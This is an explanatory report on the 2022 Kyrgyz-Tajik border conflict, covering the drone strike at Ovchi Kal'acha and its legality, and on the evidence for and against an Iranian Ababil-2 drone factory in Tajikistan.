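The Kyrgyz health ministry later raised its total to 63 dead, according to 24.kg's *Forces from Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan commit apparent war crimes in 2022 conflict*. The government put civilian deaths at 13, which means about four in five of the Kyrgyz dead were soldiers or other fighters. Tajikistan has not shared a civilian count.

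### The strike on Ovchi Kal'acha

Shooting began around Ovchi Kal'acha shortly before 7 a.m. on 16 September. Many women, children and older people left the town. Others hid indoors while Tajik military vehicles drove back and forth through the central square. Human Rights Watch reconstructed the afternoon from ten witnesses, a video and a site inspection:

- **About 3 p.m.** The heads of the two countries' security services announced a ceasefire. Residents heard the news online and on the radio and came out of their shelters.
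- **About 4:50 p.m.** A funeral service ended at the mosque on the square, for a woman whom a stray bullet had killed that day. Some mourners walked to the cemetery, while others stayed to talk. Dozens of civilians were in the square.
- **About 5 p.m.** Tajik military vehicles arrived; one witness counted two armoured vehicles and four others carrying soldiers. Almost immediately a bomb exploded about 10 metres from the mosque entrance, near one of the armoured vehicles. It killed at least 10 civilians, all men, and wounded at least 13.
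- **Eight to ten minutes later.** A second strike hit a military vehicle on an adjacent street. One man who saw the aftermath said the bomb had gone in through an open hatch. Few civilians remained, and none appears to have died.

The strikes also killed or injured an unknown number of soldiers.

Tajikistan's foreign ministry gave higher civilian figures, reporting 12 dead at the mosque and six more at a school in the same town, according to Eurasianet (2022). Human Rights Watch does not describe a strike on a school, although its researchers spent several days in the town that November. Two sources also told RFE/RL of a drone attack that evening in Isfara, another Tajik district, but there is much less evidence for that attack.

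### Identifying the weapon

The investigators found 5-millimetre steel spheres in and around the square. Round impact holes clustered within 20 metres of the blast, though some were as far as 70 metres away. A survivor's X-ray showed what appeared to be a similar sphere in the body. A resident supplied photographs of two distinctive stabilising fins. A thin piece of metal from the site matched a part found in some MAM-L bombs.

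The MAM-L comes with three types of warhead: one for use against armour, a fragmentation warhead for use against people in the open, and one that kills by blast and heat. Only the fragmentation warhead contains steel spheres. The crater was small, which fits a fuse that sets the bomb off just above the ground, spreading the fragments further.

This evidence identifies the bomb better than the aircraft, because other light aircraft can also drop a MAM-L. The case for a TB2 therefore depends on who had one nearby. Satellite images from 9 and 19 September show a TB2 at Razzaqov, 34 kilometres from the square and within range. Photographs of Japarov's visit to a base in December 2021 show a TB2 carrying the fragmentation version of the bomb. Nobody has produced evidence of a Tajik TB2, so a Kyrgyz drone is by far the most likely explanation.

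### Was the strike lawful?

Tajik armoured vehicles were a legitimate target, but under the laws of war an attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Human Rights Watch judged the first strike disproportionate for two reasons. The operator had a clear live view of the target and should have seen the crowd. The bomb carried a fragmentation warhead, which kills people over a wide area, although an anti-tank version existed and an armoured vehicle stood metres from the point of impact. Human Rights Watch also called the strike apparently indiscriminate, and a war crime if those responsible acted deliberately or recklessly.

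The crew had little time to decide, because the vehicles had only just arrived. Crews also load bombs before take-off, so someone on the ground may have chosen the warhead hours earlier. But the civilians had been in the square before the vehicles came, and the crew could have held fire until the vehicles moved away from them.

Kyrgyzstan neither confirmed nor denied using its TB2s. In April 2023 its government sent Human Rights Watch a detailed reply about Tajik abuses, with 357 pages of photographs of damaged and looted buildings. It declined to answer specific questions about its own side and said it had "no information" on attacks by Kyrgyz forces. Tajikistan, whose citizens died in the square, had not answered the organisation's letters by publication.

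### Shootings, looting and arson

Most of the abuses Human Rights Watch documented did not involve drones. Kyrgyz forces fired on two ambulances and a car near the Tajik village of Chorbog, killing 10 civilians, including four children. They very likely also killed a doctor and a nurse in an ambulance at Ovchi Kal'acha, at about the time of the bombing. Shelling killed two women in the Tajik town of Khistevarz.

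Tajik forces killed at least eight civilians. Two died when soldiers shot at cars carrying families away from the fighting. Six died during the occupation of Kyrgyz villages, including two older men whom soldiers apparently shot at close range in or near their homes. People in civilian clothes looted houses while Tajik forces watched. Fires destroyed hundreds of buildings, including nearly all of the villages of Kapchygai and Dostuk, and the pattern of damage shows that people set them deliberately. The Kyrgyz government counted 418 burned houses and other buildings and 27 burned public facilities, including 12 schools. One woman's house in the village of Bakai had already burned once before, in April 2021.

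### What the drones achieved

Oryx, a website that counts military losses from photographs and video, credits the TB2 with destroying one Tajik rocket launcher and one ammunition truck. It lists six Kyrgyz vehicles as destroyed, damaged or captured, including two tanks. These are minimum figures, since the list omits the vehicle hit in the second strike at Ovchi Kal'acha.

Supporters of the drones made far larger claims on social media, including that the drones had destroyed a Tajik tank and helped retake five villages. Al-Monitor reported these claims without confirming them, and Oryx lists no destroyed Tajik tank.

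The TB2s faced little danger, because Tajik forces had no missiles in the area that could shoot one down. Yet the drones did not stop Tajik troops from overrunning the villages. A fleet of about three can destroy individual vehicles, but it cannot hold a front of more than 100 kilometres.

Human Rights Watch attributes the use of armed drones only to Kyrgyzstan. Tajikistan is accused of flying unarmed drones after the fighting. In October 2022, Kyrgyz security officials alleged that Tajikistan had made more than 10 reconnaissance flights since 25 September, and Tajikistan accused Kyrgyzstan of repeated drone incursions, according to Eurasianet's *Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan border tensions simmer amid a flurry of accusations* (2022). Neither side's claims have independent support.

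### What the machine did and what people decided

The TB2 has a remote crew but can fly a route on autopilot. Kyrgyzstan's crews are trained border service officers, according to 24.kg, which cites the president's press service. After release, the bomb steers itself towards laser light reflected from the target, but a person has to point the laser, using the live video.

People therefore chose the target in Ovchi Kal'acha and decided when to release the weapon. The legal case against the strike depends on those decisions, because it concerns what the operator could see and what the planners should have expected. Kyrgyzstan has not disclosed who flew the drone, who approved the attack, or whether the crew knew about the ceasefire.

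### Turkey and the later purchases

Turkey had supplied drones to one side in a conflict between two countries it called "friendly and brotherly". The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Press Release Regarding the Kyrgyzstan-Tajikistan Border Conflict* (2022), issued on the day of the strike, expressed hope for a quick end to the tension and did not mention drones. Novastan's *Turkey continues exporting drones to Central Asia* argues that the sales weakened Turkey's position as a mediator and gave it a reason to strengthen ties with Tajikistan.

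Turkish drone sales to Kyrgyzstan continued all the same. On 12 October 2022 Tashiev posted photographs of himself beside an Akıncı, a larger Baykar drone with a 20-metre wingspan, and called it "ours". Kyrgyzstan also acquired the Aksungur, and in January 2023 it announced that it had bought the Anka. By then it had bought every type of drone that the two main Turkish makers were producing, according to Overt Defense's *Kyrgyzstan Announces That It Has Purchased Anka UAVs From Turkey* (2023). After state employees complained about cuts to their bonuses, an official defended the spending. 24.kg's *New UAVs of Border Service demonstrated to President of Kyrgyzstan* noted that Turkish media had also reported the sale of a system for stopping small drones. Such a system could be used against the kind of reconnaissance flights that Kyrgyzstan had complained about.

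Documented drone deliveries to Tajikistan are more modest. In 2022 the United States was supplying it with $20 million worth of Puma reconnaissance drones, mainly for the Afghan border. In October 2026 the American embassy announced that the United States had given the National Guard another drone system for border security and emergencies, according to Radio Azattyk's *США передали Национальной гвардии Таджикистана беспилотную систему* (2026). It is unclear whether Tajikistan has acquired missiles that could reach a TB2 drone.

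### The border settlement and accountability

The two governments settled the border by agreement in 2025, and Japarov made his first state visit to Dushanbe that July. Officials began marking the border with pillars in July 2026, Kwan (2026) reported in *Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan Begin Installing Border Pillars After Completing Border Delimitation*. Border guards from both countries installed the first four together, and several thousand more are to follow. By the end of October 2026, the fence in Kyrgyzstan's Batken region was complete, but residents were still seeking compensation and trade was recovering slowly, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyzstan-Tajikistan Border Fencing Complete in Batken, Demarcation Continues* (2026).

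In May 2023 Human Rights Watch was still calling on both governments to investigate their own forces, and no trial over the strike appears to have followed. Kyrgyz prosecutors opened a case on "crimes against peace", according to 24.kg, but that charge normally concerns starting a war rather than how soldiers behave during it.

The International Criminal Court could in principle examine the strike, because Tajikistan is a member and the court has jurisdiction over crimes committed on a member's territory, even by nationals of a non-member such as Kyrgyzstan. But Tajikistan's membership also exposes its own soldiers to prosecution for what they did in Kyrgyz villages, so its government has little reason to ask for a case.

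## Was an Iranian drone factory ever working in Dushanbe?

The factory probably never worked, at least on any scale. Iran's chief of staff and Tajikistan's defence minister held an opening ceremony for it in front of cameras in May 2022. No confirmed Tajik-made drone has appeared in public since, and two senior Tajik officials have said privately that the factory never opened. A few Iranian drones may still have reached the Tajik army.

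### The ceremony of May 2022

Major General Mohammad Bagheri, chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, visited Tajikistan on 16 and 17 May 2022. A photograph in Iran International's *Iran Opens Factory In Tajikistan To Build Drones* (2022) shows him handing a symbolic key to the Tajik defence minister, Colonel General Sherali Mirzo. Iranian state television showed the event on 17 May, according to MEMRI's *Production Line Inaugurated In Tajikistan For Iranian UAVs* (2022). Bagheri said Iran had met its own needs and could now export military equipment to friendly countries.

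Sources disagree about the date of the opening ceremony. Iran International and RFE/RL's *Iran Drone Deal Aims For Afghan Security, Complicates Tajik-Kyrgyz Arms Race* give 17 May, while the Iranian news agency Tasnim gave 16 May, according to Asia-Plus. The earlier date fits better with the rest of Bagheri's visit. RFE/RL later reported that President Rahmon received him the day after the ceremony, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Iran Opens Ababil-2 Drone Factory in Tajikistan* dates the end of the visit to 17 May. Iran's official agency announced the opening on 17 May, so some reports may have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of the ceremony.

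Most of the details came from Iranian media. Even Asia-Plus, reporting from Dushanbe, relied on Tasnim and the official agency IRNA. Iranian reports placed the factory in Dushanbe, but RFE/RL said its location was undisclosed. The two commanders did not explain their longer-term production plans.

Iran presented the production line as "a first for both nations", in the words of Associated Press' *Iran inaugurates new drone production line in Tajikistan* (2022). In *Iran’s drone factory in Tajikistan* (2022), the political scientist Eric Lob more cautiously called it "officially" Iran's first drone plant abroad. Iran had already arranged for Venezuela to produce an older reconnaissance drone, the Mohajer-2. It had also secretly sent drone parts and know-how to the Houthi movement in Yemen from 2014, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran’s Drone Exports Worldwide*.

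### The Ababil-2

The Ababil is named after birds in the Quran. Iran built the first version late in its war with Iraq (1980–1988) and unveiled the Ababil-2 in 1999. The Ababil-2 comes in three forms: a reconnaissance aircraft, a loitering munition (which destroys itself by diving into its target), and a practice target for air-defence crews. Asia-Plus, citing the American pressure group United Against Nuclear Iran, reported that its main use was as a practice target.

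Iran claims the drone has a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of about 90 minutes. The Diplomat's *Tajik-made Iranian Drones Are Not in Ukraine Either* (2022) gives a combat range of 120 kilometres, a top speed of 370 kilometres an hour and a wingspan of 3.25 metres. TurDef's *Tajikistan's TB2 UAVs are actually Iranian Ebabil-2s* gives a range of 150 kilometres and an endurance of three hours. It attributes the range limit to the radio link, which needs a clear line of sight between the drone and its ground station. Tajikistan's mountains would often block that link.

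The Bayraktar TB2 has nearly four times the wingspan of the Ababil-2 and can return to base after dropping its bombs. The Shahed-136, which Russia has fired at Ukrainian cities, destroys itself when it attacks, as does the attack version of the Ababil-2. The Diplomat puts the Shahed-136's range at 1,800 to 2,500 kilometres, around ten times what Iran claims for the Ababil-2, and its top speed at half the Ababil-2's.

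Jeremy Binnie, an analyst at the defence publisher Janes, told RFE/RL that the ceremony footage appeared to show an attack version of the Ababil-2 recently added to the Revolutionary Guards' naval arsenal. He did not know whether Tajikistan would make that version. He also thought the Ababil-2 was a poor choice against militants. The Mohajer-6, a more advanced Iranian drone, can watch an area continuously and launch guided weapons.

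### Why each government wanted the deal

Relations between the two countries had broken down in 2015, when Iran received Muhiddin Kabiri, the leader of Tajikistan's banned Islamic Renaissance Party. The two governments signed security agreements in 2019 and set up a joint military committee during Mirzo's visit to Tehran in April 2021. The Jamestown Foundation traces the factory to that committee. Trade more than doubled, from about $55 million in 2020 to $121 million in 2021, according to Lob. Two weeks after the ceremony, Rahmon made his first visit to Tehran in nine years. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, told him that drones had become important to countries' security.

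Iran and Tajikistan both border Afghanistan, where the Taliban returned to power in August 2021. Tajikistan was the only Central Asian state to oppose the takeover publicly. Russia's base in Tajikistan was short of troops and reconnaissance drones because of the war in Ukraine, and according to Lob, this shortage was the reported reason for the factory contract. Kyrgyzstan's purchase of TB2 drones gave Tajikistan another reason to seek its own.

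Iran wanted customers for its arms. A UN embargo on its arms trade had expired in October 2020, although limits on missile technology, which also covered some drones, ran until October 2023. Binnie noted that most Iranian arms exports had been gifts to allied militant groups, so a foreign government's interest would help validate the equipment. Lob added two other motives, competing with Turkey and protecting production from sabotage. Attackers had reportedly destroyed hundreds of drones at an Iranian airbase in February 2022, and many suspected Israel. Production abroad might be safer, though Lob warned that Israel could strike the Tajik plant too.

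The Ababil-2 would have done little to meet Tajikistan's military needs, since it could not patrol the Afghan border for long or match a TB2. Iran had more to gain from the announcement itself, because television pictures of a foreign partner could improve Iran's image even if the factory never made a drone.

### Reactions in Moscow and Washington

Russian officials said nothing publicly about the deal. The Jamestown Foundation suggested that Moscow might welcome it, since Russia would rather its Central Asian allies get arms from Iran and China than from Turkey or Western countries.

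The United States had more reason to object, because it gives Tajikistan military aid. In autumn 2022 a spokesman for the US embassy in Dushanbe said it knew of reports that Tajikistan was making Iranian drones. He warned that military cooperation with Iran carried a high risk of sanctions (Orisbayev, Mejlumyan and Lillis, 2022, *Tajikistan denies it is delivering Iran-designed drones to Russia*).

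### The denial of supplies to Russia

By October 2022 Russia was attacking Ukrainian cities with Iranian drones. Sergei Danilov, a Middle East commentator, told the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske that some of the drones might have come from Tajikistan or Syria, but he offered no documents. The journalist Dmitry Gordon then said workers were assembling the drones in Uzbekistan, and later said he had meant Tajikistan.

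Uzbekistan's foreign ministry denied the claim on 27 October, saying the country had no military-technical cooperation with Iran and assembled no Iranian military equipment. Three days later, Tajikistan's foreign ministry called the report about Tajikistan unfounded and said the country "does not export military equipment to third countries", according to Asia-Plus' *Tajik MFA denies report about assembly of Iranian drones in Tajikistan*.

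The Tajik statement is harder to interpret. Al-Monitor's *Tajikistan, Uzbekistan deny assembling Iranian drones used in Ukraine* (2022) treats it as a denial of assembly, but RFE/RL says the ministry neither confirmed nor denied that the factory existed. RFE/RL's reading is safer, because the ministry was answering a claim about drones "killing Ukrainians" and did not address drones for Tajikistan's own army. If there was no factory, the ministry's simplest answer would have been to say so, but it may have wanted to avoid embarrassing Iran, or its own defence minister, five months after the ceremony.

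The evidence on the supplies favours Tajikistan. The Diplomat pointed out that Russia did not operate the Ababil-2 and that observers in Ukraine would have recognised it. It also said it was unclear whether the factory had produced anything. Kabiri, by then in exile, still said in Espreso's *Iranian Shahed kamikaze drones can be assembled in Tajikistan* that the factory existed and was probably working. But his evidence was the public ceremony, and he is an opponent of the government.

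### The 2026 investigation

RFE/RL, a broadcaster long funded by the US Congress, returned to the subject on 31 March 2026. Its reporters wrote to the Tajik ministries of defence, foreign affairs and industry but received no official reply. Neither of the ceremony's hosts was still in office. Mirzo had lost his post in January 2025, and an air strike had killed Bagheri that June during the war between Israel and Iran.

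Two high-ranking officials in Dushanbe said privately that the factory had never opened. One was "1,000 percent sure" that it did not exist. One of the two also said that the inauguration was staged for Iranian propaganda, without explaining its aims. The officials were in a position to know, but they had a motive to deny the factory's existence because the United States was at war with Iran that month, and an Iranian weapons plant in Dushanbe could have become a target or a reason for sanctions.

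A Western diplomat in Dushanbe had heard nothing about the factory since the original news, and thought the Americans would have asked about it if it existed. The US embassy's statement in 2022 shows that the Americans had at least noticed the reports. The diplomat's account is therefore evidence that discussion of the factory died down, but weaker evidence of what American intelligence knew.

The satellite evidence against a factory is weaker than it first appears. Asia-Plus' *Iran claims drone factory in Tajikistan, but no evidence surfaces*, a summary of the investigation, has a section headed "No trace in satellite imagery", but the original article describes no search of satellite images. It quotes Igor Semyvolos, who directs a Middle East research centre in Kyiv, as saying that public imagery and other open data would probably have revealed production. His argument is reasonable for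 a large plant, but a drone this small can be built in an ordinary workshop, and satellites cannot see inside one. Some observers have suggested a site near Ayni airbase, outside the capital, where military activity would attract little notice.

### Looking for the drones

The best evidence that Tajikistan received some drones comes from Oryx. Mitzer and Oliemans (2019) mark one configuration of the Ababil-2 as "supplied to Tajikistan" in a list of Iran's drones that has been updated since 2019. Their separate list of foreign operators, Mitzer and Oliemans (2022), includes Tajikistan and is limited to drones confirmed in service. Oryx works from photographs, which gives these entries some weight. But the photographs may be from the ceremony itself, and a drone that Iran supplied was not necessarily made in Tajikistan.

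AsiaNews (2025) also lists Iranian drones in Tajikistan's arsenal, along with Russian, Chinese and American ones. A large drone, apparently of military design, crashed near Dushanbe, not far from Ayni, but Asia-Plus' *Police secure area after mystery drone crash near Tajik capital* does not identify its owner. Tajik drones were absent from the September 2022 fighting, but this proves little because a new factory may not have been able to deliver any within four months.

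Parades provide little evidence that the factory ever worked. At a parade in February 2025, the army displayed four Chinese HQ-17AE air-defence vehicles, which can shoot down drones. Army Recognition's *Tajikistan Debuts Chinese-Made HQ-17AE Air Defense System During Armed Forces Anniversary Parade* (2025) mentions no Iranian equipment, but the article is about the new missiles and could have left out a few small drones.

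Surveys of the region's arms industry provide better evidence. Jardine and Lemon (2026), in *Central Asia Diversifies and Indigenizes Defense Procurement to Limit Reliance on Moscow*, discuss drone production in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan but not in Tajikistan. They report that a facility run by Kazakhstan's airborne troops made 100 drones in its first three months. No production figure has been published for the Tajik production line in the four years since it was announced.

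American documents also give little sign of a working factory. In June 2023 four US government departments warned industry about Iran's drone programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on Iran’s UAV-Related Activities* (2023), which contains the warning, cites reports that Iran "has offered" production technology and facilities to Tajikistan, but does not say that production had begun. It lists Iranian companies under sanctions and mentions others in Russia, China and Turkey, but names no Tajik firm. The American gift of drones to the National Guard in October 2026 is also weak evidence against a working factory. American law allows Washington to cut off aid to foreign bodies that acquire certain weapons technology from Iran, but does not require it in every case.

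Trade totals cannot show whether the factory was working, because parts for a few small drones would barely change them. In March 2026 Tajikistan sent 110 trucks to Iran carrying what it said was more than 3,600 tons of humanitarian aid, according to an article reposted by the Tehran Chamber of Commerce. The Polish outlet Defence24 suggested that the convoy might be hiding weapons, partly because it assumed the drone factory was operating, so the convoy is not independent evidence of the factory.

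In October 2024 Tajikistan's industry ministry and AI Council signed a memorandum for another drone project, with QullaAI, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, to produce AI-powered drones for civilian and defence use. Asia-Plus' *Tajikistan expected to launch production of AI-powered drones* (2024) took the news from a zypl.ai press release. The memorandum is only a statement of intent, and it is not evidence that the earlier Iranian line was working.

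### Four explanations

| Explanation | What one would expect | What has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| A working factory kept quiet | Regular deliveries to Tajik units, drones in exercises, imports of parts, perhaps sanctions | No confirmed Tajik-made drone; no Tajik firm named in the 2023 US warning |
| A small assembly line | A handful of drones and few outward signs | Oryx's entries, which do not establish where the drones were made |
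| A project dropped for fear of sanctions | Some preparation, then silence | Silence after 2022; officials who say the factory never opened |
| A ceremony staged for publicity | Speeches and pictures, with no production | The same silence; one official who says it was staged |

A working factory is the least likely of the four possibilities. Tajikistan could have kept the location secret, but drones in regular service would have been harder to hide for four years. Officials might also have shown them off, as Kyrgyzstan did with its TB2s.

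A small assembly line is harder to rule out. Iran could have sent a few kits for Tajik technicians to put together, which would not have required a large building or steady imports. The Oryx entries are consistent with either this or a shipment of finished drones.

Semyvolos favours the idea that Tajikistan quietly slowed the project as Iranian drones became politically sensitive. The timing supports him, since Iran began sending Shaheds to Russia in the summer after the ceremony, and the American embassy was warning about sanctions by autumn. Lob, who had treated the factory as real in 2022, told RFE/RL that a staged opening could have helped Iran show that it still had friends.

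The last two explanations can both be true. The governments may have held the ceremony before they had a working production line, then abandoned the plan when the risks grew. That fits the evidence best, though the private denials came from officials with a reason to distance Tajikistan from Iran. Photographs of Ababil-2s with Tajik units, taken somewhere other than the ceremony, would show that the army had received the drones. Proof of a factory would also require evidence of where they were built, such as production records or markings on the parts.
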